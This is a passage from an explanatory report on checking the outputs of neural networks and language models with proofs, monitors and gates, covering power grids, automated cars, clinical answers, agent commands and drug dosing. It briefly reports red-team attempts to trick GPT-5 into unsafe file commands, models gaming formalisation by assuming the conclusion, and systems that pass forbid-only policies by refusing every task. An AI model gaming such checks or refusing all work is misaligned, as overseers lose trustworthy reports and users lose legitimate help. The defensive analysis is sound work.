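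Checking that a plan stays within its limits is much easier. Given the voltage at every node, a checker can calculate every power flow with ordinary arithmetic and compare it with the limit. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) instead verified the neural network before anyone used it. They used bound propagation, the method behind some robustness certificates, and allowed each customer's demand to vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. They also added the calculated worst case to the training, so that the network learned to reduce it.

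For networks that predict the voltage at every node, the table shows the furthest that any voltage falls outside its limits, as a fraction of the nominal voltage. The test figures come from 5,000 sample cases, and the proved figures hold for every demand in the range.

| Grid | Ordinary training: tests | Ordinary training: proved | Worst-case training: tests | Worst-case training: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
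| 57 nodes | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 nodes | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 nodes | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 nodes | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Worst-case training greatly reduced the proved bounds on violations, but not to a safe level. A figure of 0.35 means the proof cannot rule out a voltage outside its limit by 35% of the nominal value, and Giraud and colleagues accept that this may be too much for widespread use. The true worst violation may be much smaller, because the calculation gives only an upper bound and stopped after 100 or 300 seconds. On the 57-node grid, the method did prove that the network would never overload a line at any demand in the range.

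A proof of this kind covers every later output, so the operator needs neither a check nor a fallback while the network is running. But a single bad case anywhere in the range makes the proof fail, even if that case never occurs. Klamkin and colleagues consider such screening too pessimistic for this reason. Giraud and colleagues also trained networks to predict generator settings. As they narrowed the range towards a single demand, the proved violations of those networks fell to at most 5% of their original size, which suggests that claims about narrower ranges are easier to prove.

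The voltage networks also had a fault that a check of each output would have exposed. Voltages determine how much power reaches each customer, and the predicted voltages did not quite match real demand. On the 793-node grid, the network with worst-case training matched total demand to within about 1.3%, but the average match at individual loads was only about 85%. A checker with the actual demand could reject such a plan in a fraction of a second. Even frequent rejections might be acceptable, because these networks were between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver.

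In *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied local power grids in which solar panels can push voltages too high. Every ten seconds, their neural network takes the latest measured voltages and proposes a small change in the panels' output, rather than predicting a finished plan. They prove that any violation of the limits stays below an amount the operator can calculate in advance, a property they call "practical feasibility". An operator who needs voltages to stay below 1.05 times nominal can therefore train the neural network with a slightly lower limit.

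In a simulation with 93 nodes, each step took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 771 milliseconds for a conventional solver. Voltages still rose slightly above the limit of 1.05 for short periods. A network trained to directly predict the finished plan broke the limit more often, although it wasted less solar power. The guarantee applies to the method rather than to any single output, and it depends on how closely the neural network matches the calculation it replaces. But the operator can see from the regular measurements, within seconds, whether the last change worked.

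### Proving a manoeuvre safe

Grid operators can forecast demand fairly well, but an automated car has to plan around other road users, whose movements nobody can predict exactly. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) handles this with *reachable sets*. For each moment in the near future, the car's software calculates every place another road user could occupy, given limits on how they move and on how wrong the sensors may be. If the car's planned path never overlaps with these sets, no behaviour within the limits can lead to a collision. Althoff and Dolan tested the method on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

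The result depends on which behaviours the sets include. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) considers two extremes. If the sets include only the most likely movements, the car may hit someone who does something unusual. If they include every physically possible movement, the car can't pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might swerve. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) uses an intermediate standard called *legal safety*, which requires the car to avoid a collision whatever the others do, as long as they obey the traffic rules. If the programmers leave out a rule, the sets become larger than necessary, which makes the car more cautious but no less safe.

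Reachable sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who can move at 2 metres a second could be up to 2 metres away after one second and 10 metres away after five. Most plans that look several seconds ahead therefore overlap with some set, even if they are perfectly sensible. Pek and colleagues solve this by checking only the beginning of each plan and attaching a *fail-safe manoeuvre* to it, which brings the car to a stop in a safe place. The process repeats as the car drives:

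1. A planner, which may be a learned model, proposes a path.
2. The safety software calculates the reachable sets of the other road users.
3. It checks that the first part of the path avoids those sets, and looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that starts where this part ends and also avoids them.
4. If it succeeds in time, the car drives the first part. If not, the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its stored fail-safe manoeuvre if necessary.

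The car stays safe by induction. It begins parked, which is safe. While following a plan that has passed the check, it can switch to the next plan if that one passes too. Otherwise, it can use the stored manoeuvre, which is still safe because its proof already covers everything other road users could lawfully do.

The end of the manoeuvre needs care, since the car must remain safe after the last calculated moment. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, require it to end in a state from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely, for example at a sufficient distance from the vehicle ahead. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres a second behind a vehicle travelling at 10. Both can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The car then needs a distance of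 at least

15² / (2 × 5) − 10² / (2 × 5) + 0.3 × 15 = 22.5 − 10 + 4.5 = 17 metres.

The fail-safe manoeuvre works like a certificate, because it may be hard to find but is easy to check against the reachable sets. An untrusted model could in principle supply the manoeuvre, but the safety software has to calculate the sets itself, because a planner could get a dangerous manoeuvre accepted by supplying sets that were too small. Pek and Althoff also exclude machine learning from the search for fail-safe manoeuvres, because the search has to meet strict time limits and be open to audit.

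### Results on the road

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series car, using foam dummies and simulated traffic as obstacles. To make the test harder, they wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. In one experiment, the car accelerated to about 10 metres a second towards a dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe manoeuvre stopped it just in front of the dummy. In another, the car swerved into the next lane to avoid a pedestrian. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments.

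Pek and Althoff also examined how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove the same car four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and the software checked the recordings afterwards. On the drive where it would have intervened most often, 101 of 6,157 checks failed (1.64%). They examined each failure and reported the share due to each cause, which the table converts into numbers of checks.

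| Reason for the failed check | Number | Was the situation unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The sensor data were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The program that searches for manoeuvres failed | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead had left the area of the map | 7 | No |

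Slightly more than half of the failures were false alarms, and most of those came from missing rules. In one case, the software predicted that an oncoming vehicle would turn across the car's path, although that vehicle had to give way. The drives took about 23 minutes on average, so a check failed about once every 14 seconds. The interventions would have been short, however. The longest unjustified one would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

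The evidence from ordinary traffic is limited because a person drove throughout, so nobody could see how other road users would have reacted to the interventions. The experiments with actual interventions took place in staged situations. Even many more tests would be too few to demonstrate safety. Koschi cites a calculation that cars would have to cover about 8 billion kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers, which would take 1,000 cars more than 12 years of non-stop driving.

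The checks are fast enough to use while driving. Koschi reports an average computing time of 177 milliseconds for the urban scenes that Pek and colleagues recorded, which included a left turn across oncoming traffic. A car at 15 metres a second travels about 2.7 metres in that time. On Pek and Althoff's commuter route, the computation took about 36 milliseconds on average, 20 to predict the movements of other road users and 16 to find a manoeuvre.

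### What perception must supply

The proof assumes that cameras and other sensors correctly supply the position, speed and type of every relevant road user, with a correct limit on the error of each measurement. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. The software also needs an accurate map of the lanes, and the car must follow its planned path closely. A designer can allow for steering and braking errors by treating every obstacle as slightly larger than it is.

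Some gaps in this picture make the car drive more cautiously. If a measurement is uncertain, the reachable set grows and the check is more likely to fail, as it did 18 times on the commuter route. In places hidden from the sensors, such as the road behind a parked van, Koschi's software adds imaginary road users who might emerge at any moment.

Failing to detect a pedestrian is far more dangerous. The software calculates no reachable set for that person, so a path straight through them can pass the check. As with the mistyped weight in the dose example, the proof is valid for a situation that does not exist. The laser-based detector in the Synergistic Simplex design addresses part of this problem.

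The guarantee also assumes that other road users obey the law. If the software detects someone breaking a rule, it can widen that person's reachable set, but it may detect the violation too late when a driver suddenly cuts in. Legal safety therefore means that the car does not cause accidents, though it may still be involved in them. The proof could help settle liability after a collision because, as Pek and Althoff point out, the manufacturer could use it to show that someone else had broken the rules.

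### Checking a learned certificate as the system runs

A fail-safe manoeuvre justifies one plan. Control engineers also use certificates that justify a controller's behaviour in every state the system can reach. A common kind is a *barrier function*, a formula B that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or more in every starting state.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
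3. Wherever B is zero, the controller's action does not make it fall.

If all three hold, the system can never become unsafe, because B would have to fall below zero first. For the car approaching a parked lorry in the earlier example, B could be the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. With 45 metres left and a stopping distance of 40, B is 5. If B drops to zero and the controller brakes fully, the distance to the lorry and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays at zero and the car stops just before it reaches the lorry.

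For more complicated systems, developers can train a neural network to act as B. Such a *neural certificate* may violate the conditions in some states, so someone has to verify it, but checking every state quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. If a check needs 100 points along each dimension, a six-dimensional system needs 100⁶ points, or a trillion, while a single path through its states needs only about 100.

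*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural-network certificate only where the system might soon go. At each step, the monitor calculates all the states the system could reach within a chosen time, whatever the controller does within its known limits. If none of these is unsafe, the system continues. Otherwise the monitor finds the nearby boundary where the certificate's value is zero and verifies the certificate's conditions there. This is quick because the network divides the state space into many small regions, and in each region the conditions reduce to simple linear inequalities. If a condition fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

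The method was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit. The satellite's state has three position and three velocity values, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. A conventional tool verified the two smallest certificates in 50 and 253 seconds, but after two hours the tool had found no answer for a larger one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every certificate, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

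In 323 simulated approaches using a 16-layer certificate known to be faulty, the monitor found the fault in only 5 when it checked 4 seconds ahead, but in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The shorter checks were not necessarily wrong, because a faulty certificate can still be valid along part of a path. A warning also doesn't prove that the satellite would have become unsafe, since the monitor checks many states that the satellite may never enter.

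The guarantee depends on timing. If the fail-safe response takes 10 seconds and the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 10.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues report average times, which do not rule out an occasional check that takes too long. They expect checks to require the most work near the boundary, where the monitor may have to verify many regions at once and the system has the least time left to react.

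## Language-model answers, actions and code

A checker can compare the numbers in a power-grid plan with written limits, but a language model usually produces free text, such as a letter to a patient, and nobody has a formal specification for a whole letter. Parts of the text can have a formal specification, such as a claim that a patient's kidney function is within a drug's permitted range, an instruction to pay an invoice, or a computer program. Developers can let the model propose an answer or an action, use software to translate those parts into logic, and use a checker to decide whether to release them.

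### One clinical answer from draft to release

In a May 2026 paper from the company Ascendr, Koomullil designed such a boundary using the proof language Lean. The main example is the clinical tool described earlier. A doctor asks whether a 62-year-old with an irregular heartbeat can take one of the newer blood thinners. The model recommends apixaban and falsely says that the patient's kidney function of 22 millilitres per minute is within range. In the example, the drug's label requires at least 25 for the standard dose.

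| Stage | What happens | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The answer becomes 12 separate claims, each with a weight | A language model |
| Translation | Each claim gets scores for how strongly the retrieved documents support or contradict it; the kidney claim scores 0.89 for contradiction | A language model |
| Proof | Supported claims carry 92% of the weight and contradicted claims 8%, which is above the 5% limit, so the full answer fails | Lean's proof checker |
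| Release | The system drops the kidney claim, keeps the other 11 and blocks an order for the standard dose, because 22 is below 25 | Fixed rules that Lean checks |

The proof establishes that the weights add up as stated and that the system followed its release rule, but not that the label contradicts the claim. The language model made that judgment, and if it had missed the contradiction, Lean would have accepted a proof that the answer could be released.

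Koomullil lists five assumptions that mathematics cannot remove. Three concern language: whether two wordings mean the same thing, whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and whether the list of claims captures the whole answer. The other two are that the confidence scores for reasoning steps are reliable and that repeated samples from the model are independent. Koomullil wants users of the system to keep test evidence for each assumption and to renew the evidence on support and contradiction every month.

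The release rule also has weaknesses. The 5% limit applies to the whole answer, so in an answer with 30 equally weighted claims, one dangerous false claim would count for only 3.3% and pass. Dropping a claim can also make an answer worse. Without the kidney claim, the remaining text still recommends apixaban but may no longer mention the kidneys. Koomullil's version of the released answer includes a warning that the standard dose is outside the label, but deleting claims cannot add a warning. A model would have to write it, and the system would have to run its check again. The block on the order is more reliable because it only compares two numbers.

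The clinical figures are illustrative, and Koomullil only outlines how the design might apply to finance.

### Contradictions planted in answers

Koomullil tested the comparison of claims with documents using general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA, a public collection. A language model wrote short answers from supporting passages. The test set contained 264 answers with one claim altered to contradict the passages and 203 unaltered answers.

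| Method | Altered answers caught | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 264 (100%) | 13 (6.4%) |
| Contradiction score alone | 258 (97.7%) | 9 (4.4%) |
| Similarity between answer and passages | 262 (99.2%) | 47 (23.2%) |

Most of the benefit came from asking a language model whether the passages contradicted a claim. The full gate caught six more altered answers than that check alone, but also blocked four more unaltered ones.

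The perfect score should be treated with some caution because GPT-5 both looked for the contradictions and was one of three models that voted on which altered answers to include. Contradictions that GPT-5 could not recognise were therefore less likely to be in the test. Koomullil also reworded three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. A stricter threshold from those runs blocked 22.7% of unaltered answers. Even without these problems, 264 successes in a row could not rule out a miss rate of about 1%.

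### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a similar check. It advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) and recommends the product to organisations in finance, healthcare and legal services.

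AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) describes a way to check a chatbot's answers against a policy document, and demonstrates it with rules for approving mortgages. A customer uploads the document, language models translate it once into logical rules, and experts can correct the result. When the chatbot later answers a question, several language models, normally three, separately translate the answer into logic. If their translations agree, a solver works out whether the rules make the answer true, make it false or leave it open.

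*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example in which a solver found an error in a chatbot's answer that two language models missed when they judged it. A park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax, so a senior pays ($22.50 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75. The chatbot therefore tells a senior with $35.40 that it isn't enough. But the park also sells $15 of credit for $9, and using credit reduces the discount to 25%. The price before tax is then $28.125 + $10 = $38.125, which the senior can cover with the credit and $23.125 in cash. Including tax, the senior spends ($9 + $23.125) × 1.1, or about $35.34.

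An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at AWS, then tested the system on 563 answers about policy documents. They ran each answer three times, using rules that no expert had corrected.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong approvals as a share of all decisions | 10 of 1,689 (0.6%) |
| Share of incorrect answers approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
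| Share of correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Share of answers classified correctly | 717 of 1,689 (42.4%) |

An and colleagues define "soundness" as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, which gives 99.4%. A system that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure. The measure is also an average over test cases, so it is much weaker than soundness in an interactive proof. AWS's launch post does not explain its 99% figure, but it probably comes from this measure.

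An and colleagues chose the measure because companies that run chatbots wanted to know how likely any given request was to receive a wrong answer that had been approved. That measure is reasonable for the company, but a customer who has just received an approved answer needs the 5.6% figure, which would be higher if more of the chatbot's answers were wrong before checking.

The system approved only 11% of answers in this test. At the prices in the earlier dose-scheduling example, having a clinician redo the other 89% would cost nearly as much as the avoided errors would save.

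A chatbot can instead use the solver's explanation to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Repeated revision could lead to more wrong answers being approved, but a small test found little sign of this. After up to ten revisions, the system approved an answer to one of 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents. Other methods approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

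Expert review of the rules helps too. The automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy produced one rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and another that passengers denied boarding do. The policy treats the second case as an exception, but the translated rules contradicted each other. Reviewers spent several hours correcting such problems. Before the review, two of the 13 approvals in a set of 62 tests were wrong. Afterwards, all 20 approvals were right. However, the reviewers had seen some of the tests. Only 18 of the 62 answers should have failed, so a system that approves about 15% of wrong answers could still have produced this result.

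AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes further limits. A "valid" result covers only what the rules have a variable for, so the check might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is genuine. The product also reports its findings but doesn't block bad answers, so the customer's software has to do that.

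### Errors in translation

A solver cannot detect when a formula differs in meaning from the sentence it translates. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) measured how often this happens with three small open models. On three standard sets of simple English sentences, between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference, but on a new set of longer sentences, only 23% of 3,000 translations did. Of the rest, 1,288 were malformed, which software can detect easily, and 1,020 were well-formed but did not match the reference. The best current models would probably do better, and the study did not test Amazon's product.

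Some sentences also have more than one correct translation. "A doctor must approve every dose" could mean that one doctor must approve them all or that each dose needs approval from any doctor. Clark and Katz cite reviews in which people found such ambiguity in up to 48% of sentences.

FOL-Proof uses a grammar of English written by linguists to work out the possible meanings of a sentence. A solver then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the software cannot analyse the sentence fully, it gives no verdict. The table shows the results when the researchers used translated sentences to answer logic questions, first without checks and then with every sentence checked.

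| Question set | Answered correctly, no check | Accuracy of answers given, no check | Answered correctly, with check | Accuracy of answers given, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 76.5% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 85.3% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 51.1% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

The check removed every wrong answer, but on ProofWriter it left about three-quarters of the questions unanswered, because a single unverified sentence stops the whole problem from being solved. It occasionally accepted an unlikely meaning, such as reading "some dose is not safe" as "no dose is safe". Refund policies and drug labels are much harder to analyse than these question sets, and each new field needs its own rules for turning the grammar's output into logic.

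Asking a language model to compare the sentence with the formula is easier but less reliable. On the longer sentences, the best of the small models accepted 98.8% of correct formulas but also half of the formulas with a deliberate error. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge, and a manual review of 50 of its verdicts found six subtle errors it had missed. The paper also describes a more serious problem, in which a model lists the conclusion it is supposed to prove as an assumption, so the proof is valid but doesn't show that the conclusion follows from the original assumptions.

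In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas transport and wildlife laws into logic, back into English and into logic again. A solver then compared the two formulas. Rules that failed this comparison had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from their original meaning as rules that passed. A match is useful evidence that the translation is faithful, but the comparison cannot detect a mistake that appears in both formulas.

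### Checking an agent's actions

An agent's output is often a command with a few fields, which is easier to translate than prose. Before the command runs, a checker can test conditions such as whether a file belongs to the user, is in a permitted folder and is more than 30 days old.

Koomullil tested such a gate on an agent that managed files. Koomullil first tried to trick GPT-5 into proposing unsafe commands, but more than 95% of the attempts failed, so 18 unsafe commands were inserted directly. The gate blocked 12 of them (67%), compared with five (28%) for a list of forbidden command patterns. The gate also allowed all six legitimate commands that changed or deleted files. Its block rate missed Koomullil's target of 95%, and with only 18 unsafe commands, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 44% to 89%.

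All six misses came from the rules. One task allowed the agent to delete up to five files. Koomullil tried six deletions and counted them all as unsafe, but the gate allowed the first five, as the rule permitted. The other miss was an attempt to move a recently changed file, because the rule for moving files in that task did not include a check on their age. The 67% therefore mostly measures how well the written rules matched Koomullil's idea of an unsafe action.

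This kind of gate needs access to all the relevant data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action meets an agreed policy. The recipient can check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing private data.

The method turns the policy into an expression that equals zero when the action complies and is positive otherwise. An equality becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a refund R must equal the price paid P, and either the ticket must be flexible (F = 1) or a manager must have approved the refund (M = 1). The expression is

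(R − P)² + (F − 1)² × (M − 1)².

For a £200 refund with approval on an inflexible £200 ticket, the value is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0. Without approval it is 1, and for a £210 refund with approval it is 100. The agent's software then has to prove that the value is zero. This proof shows that the refund complies with the policy, whereas an integrity proof could show which model chose the refund.

Gabbay only outlines the approach and has not tested it on real agents. The encoding is kept simple for explanation and would need changes for practical use. For example, proof systems use modular arithmetic, in which the values for two broken conditions could add up to zero, as 2² + 3² does modulo 13. Gabbay notes that the policy itself still has to be right. The manager's approval would also need separate evidence, such as a digital signature.

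Another weakness of a policy that only forbids things is that a system can satisfy it by refusing every task, as Gopinath (2026) points out in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*. Gopinath therefore also specifies what a system must be able to do. The paper proposes running proof checkers alongside teams of AI agents, so that a joint action takes effect only if every agent involved agrees and the supervising component's conditions hold. Lean has checked the main theorem, but someone would still have to prove that a working system matches the mathematical model.

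### Why code is the strongest case

A program is also text, but it has a precise meaning, so one proof can cover its behaviour on every input. A hospital that wants a language model to calculate doses could ask it for each patient's dose and check every answer. It could instead ask once for a program that calculates doses, with a proof that no result ever exceeds the written limits. The hospital then doesn't need a new proof for each dose or a fallback for missing proofs. Staff can enter the patient's weight in a form, so nobody has to translate a sentence into logic.

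Such proofs used to take years of labour. The cybersecurity call from Ammann's programme at ARIA gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years.

Language models can now do much of this work. The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications. For each one, models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny (a language designed for verification), 44% in Verus (a verification tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

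*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tested ways of deciding whether programs meet their specifications, using 103 correct programs and 103 incorrect ones. A language model that simply gave its opinion was wrong 58 times, and 56 of those errors were rejections of correct programs. The paper's method gives a verdict only when a formal artifact supports it, and 92% of its verdicts were right. One possible reason for the wrong verdicts is that a model can misstate the program or its requirements when it translates them for the proof tool.

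### Specifications that are too weak

A correct proof can also be nearly useless if the specification is too weak. For example, if a refund calculator's specification requires only that the refund be between zero and the price paid, a program that always returns zero meets it. The benchmark's success rates do not show whether its specifications rule out such programs.

The risk grows when a model writes the specification too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that models can cover only the common cases or leave out part of a statement. Each omission makes the specification easier to satisfy, so a proof may succeed only because a requirement is missing.

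People need help to review specifications accurately. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied the rules that determine who may use which data in a cloud system. On the hardest part of the task, people reviewing a change to the rules were right 39% of the time without help and 93% of the time with a tool that calculated which requests the rules allowed and described them in readable form. Language models on their own explained the rules fluently but were not precise enough to replace the calculation.

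### What cheaper proofs change

AI systems have also become good at writing machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. Proofs about software require much the same work, so they should keep getting easier to find.

This changes which projects are worthwhile. In the earlier hospital example, if AI reduced the cost of the specification and checker from £500,000 to £100,000, the hospital would recover the cost after about 1,200 dose schedules instead of 6,000. But cheaper proofs would not increase the share of the harm that the specification covers.

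Formal statements are easier to check against their intended meaning in mathematics than in most policies and software. A famous theorem often takes only a line or two to state, and many mathematicians can confirm that the formal version matches what they meant. Rules for refunds or drug doses can run to hundreds of pages. An and colleagues' software produced 1,467 logical rules from a 274-page document. At two minutes per rule, an expert would need about 49 hours to read them all once, not counting time spent looking for anything the software had left out.

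## Medicine

A checker can compare a drug dose with the limit on the label, and it can check a radiotherapy plan or a match between organ donors and recipients in a similar way. But there may be nothing to compare a diagnosis with until a biopsy or the course of the illness shows whether it is correct.

### Doses and interactions

The kidneys remove many drugs from the blood, so labels often tie the dose to kidney function. Hospitals usually estimate this instead of measuring it. For a man, the widely used Cockcroft–Gault formula gives the estimate in millilitres per minute as

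(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine),

with weight in kilograms and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, in milligrams per decilitre. An 80-year-old man who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.5 gets 60 × 60 / 108, or about 33. If a hypothetical label permits the full dose above 30, a checker can easily confirm that he qualifies. But the formula can be 20% out for an individual, and 20% less would be 27. A cautious specification could therefore require an estimate of at least 37.5 for the full dose and send this patient's case to a pharmacist.

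Checking for drug interactions mostly means looking them up. A patient who takes ten drugs has 45 pairs to compare with a list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes similar examples, such as a warning against non-selective beta blockers for a patient with asthma, or an alert about low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin. Ordinary software can make these checks without machine learning. A prescription that passes has no *listed* conflict, but the list may be out of date or the patient's record may omit a herbal remedy. The same approach works for treatment guidelines with numerical conditions. But if a guideline depends on whether pain is "severe", someone has to make that judgement before a checker can use it.

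Repeated doses are harder to check, because some of the last dose may still be in the blood when the next one arrives. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the infection at low ones. In their design, a neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They proved that, in a simplified model of a patient, the concentration never exceeds a chosen limit.

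In that model, a dose D produces after t hours a concentration of

C = D·a / (V(a − k)) × (e^(−kt) − e^(−at)),

where a is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, k is the rate at which it eliminates the drug, and V is the volume through which the drug spreads.

Suppose a is 1 per hour, k is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The concentration from a single dose rises for about 2.6 hours and then falls, and a 1,000-milligram dose adds at most 15.5 milligrams per litre.

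The proof needs only one rule about each dose:

current concentration + highest concentration the new dose can add ≤ limit.

If the blood already contains 10 milligrams per litre and the limit is 30, the rule permits a dose of 1,000 milligrams, which would add 15.5 and bring the total to 25.5. It forbids 1,500 milligrams, which would bring the total to 33.2. These totals slightly overstate the true peak because they don't subtract the old drug that the body eliminates in the meantime.

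This rule is enough for any number of doses. The next dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, so the concentration from earlier doses is already falling. If the concentration is within the limit at one decision and the new dose obeys the rule, the concentration will be within the limit at the next decision, where the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues checked this reasoning with the proof assistant Rocq. They then used a solver to check that a network obeys the rule for every permitted input.

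The argument works for any method of choosing doses. A hospital could therefore leave out the solver and use a small program to check each proposed dose against the rule, which would give a per-instance proof. This would work even for a model too large for the solver, but the hospital would need a fallback for rejected doses.

Either version would depend on the patient model. If the kidneys cleared the drug at a quarter of the assumed rate, the largest dose the rule permits in this example, about 1,290 milligrams, would raise the concentration to about 33. Vancomycin can itself cause such kidney damage. The model also describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals give vancomycin through a vein for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The rule covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would pass. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50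 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections. They also note that Rocq accepts the solver's answer as an assumption, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the result.

The theorem also doesn't fully account for any drug already in the blood at the start. That drug affects the first dose but is then left out of the total, which includes only the doses that the controller gives. At the rates above, a patient who starts with 20 milligrams per litre would still have 6 after 12 hours. This gap looks easy to repair, but it shows why someone has to compare a computer-checked theorem with what its users think it means.

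*GlucOS* (2024) describes an automated insulin pump system designed to protect doses from attacks and accidental errors. Its developers rewrote one function from existing open-source systems as 25 lines of formally verified code. They identified situations in which the user still has to act, so a fallback is still needed despite the proof.

### Radiotherapy plans

A radiotherapy machine sends beams through the body from several directions so that they overlap at the tumour. Planning software chooses the strength of each beam. The dose at any point is the sum of the beams' contributions, so a simple version of the problem is a linear program, like power-station dispatch.

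Here is an invented example with two beams. Doses are in gray, the unit of absorbed radiation.

| | Tumour | Spinal cord | Lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose per unit of beam 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dose per unit of beam 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Requirement | At least 60 | At most 45 | As low as possible |

Suppose a model proposes 44 units of beam 1 and 16 of beam 2. The tumour then receives 60 gray, the spinal cord 44.4 and the lung 10.8. A checker can confirm that the plan meets both limits. To show how close it is to the best plan, the model supplies two numbers, 0.55 and 0.5. For both beams,

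lung dose = 0.55 × tumour dose − 0.5 × spinal cord dose.

Any plan within the limits therefore gives the lung at least 0.55 × 60 − 0.5 × 45 = 10.5 gray, so the proposed plan's lung dose is within 0.3 gray of the lowest possible.

Real plans involve thousands of small beams and often limit how much of an organ may receive a high dose, for example no more than 30% of the lung above 20 gray. A checker can test such a limit by counting the points in the lung that exceed 20 gray, but these limits make it much harder to find the best plan and prove it optimal. The best plan also depends on priorities, because a doctor may accept a higher lung dose to protect the heart. A proof that the plan meets the limits is therefore probably more useful than a proof of optimality. Neither proof helps if the outline of the tumour on the scan misses part of the tumour.

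Radiotherapy departments already check individual plans before treatment. A second program, often using a different method, recalculates the dose from the patient's scan and the machine settings. A medical physicist investigates if the two results differ by more than a few per cent. Physicists did such checks by hand, with printed tables, long before machine learning. The check doesn't depend on how the planning software found the settings, so it works the same way for a neural network's plan. It also takes less computation than planning, because it calculates the dose for one plan instead of searching through many.

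However, this check has no proved bound on its soundness error. As with two code generators in aviation, its value depends on how independent the programs are. Both may use the same faulty scan or the same wrong measurements of the machine. Departments can catch some of these errors by first delivering the plan to a block of radiation detectors, but this does not show that the doctor prescribed the right dose.

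### Matching donors to recipients

Someone who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps between such pairs. Suppose there are six pairs, A to F. A can swap with B or C, and any two of D, E and F can swap. No other donors and patients are compatible.

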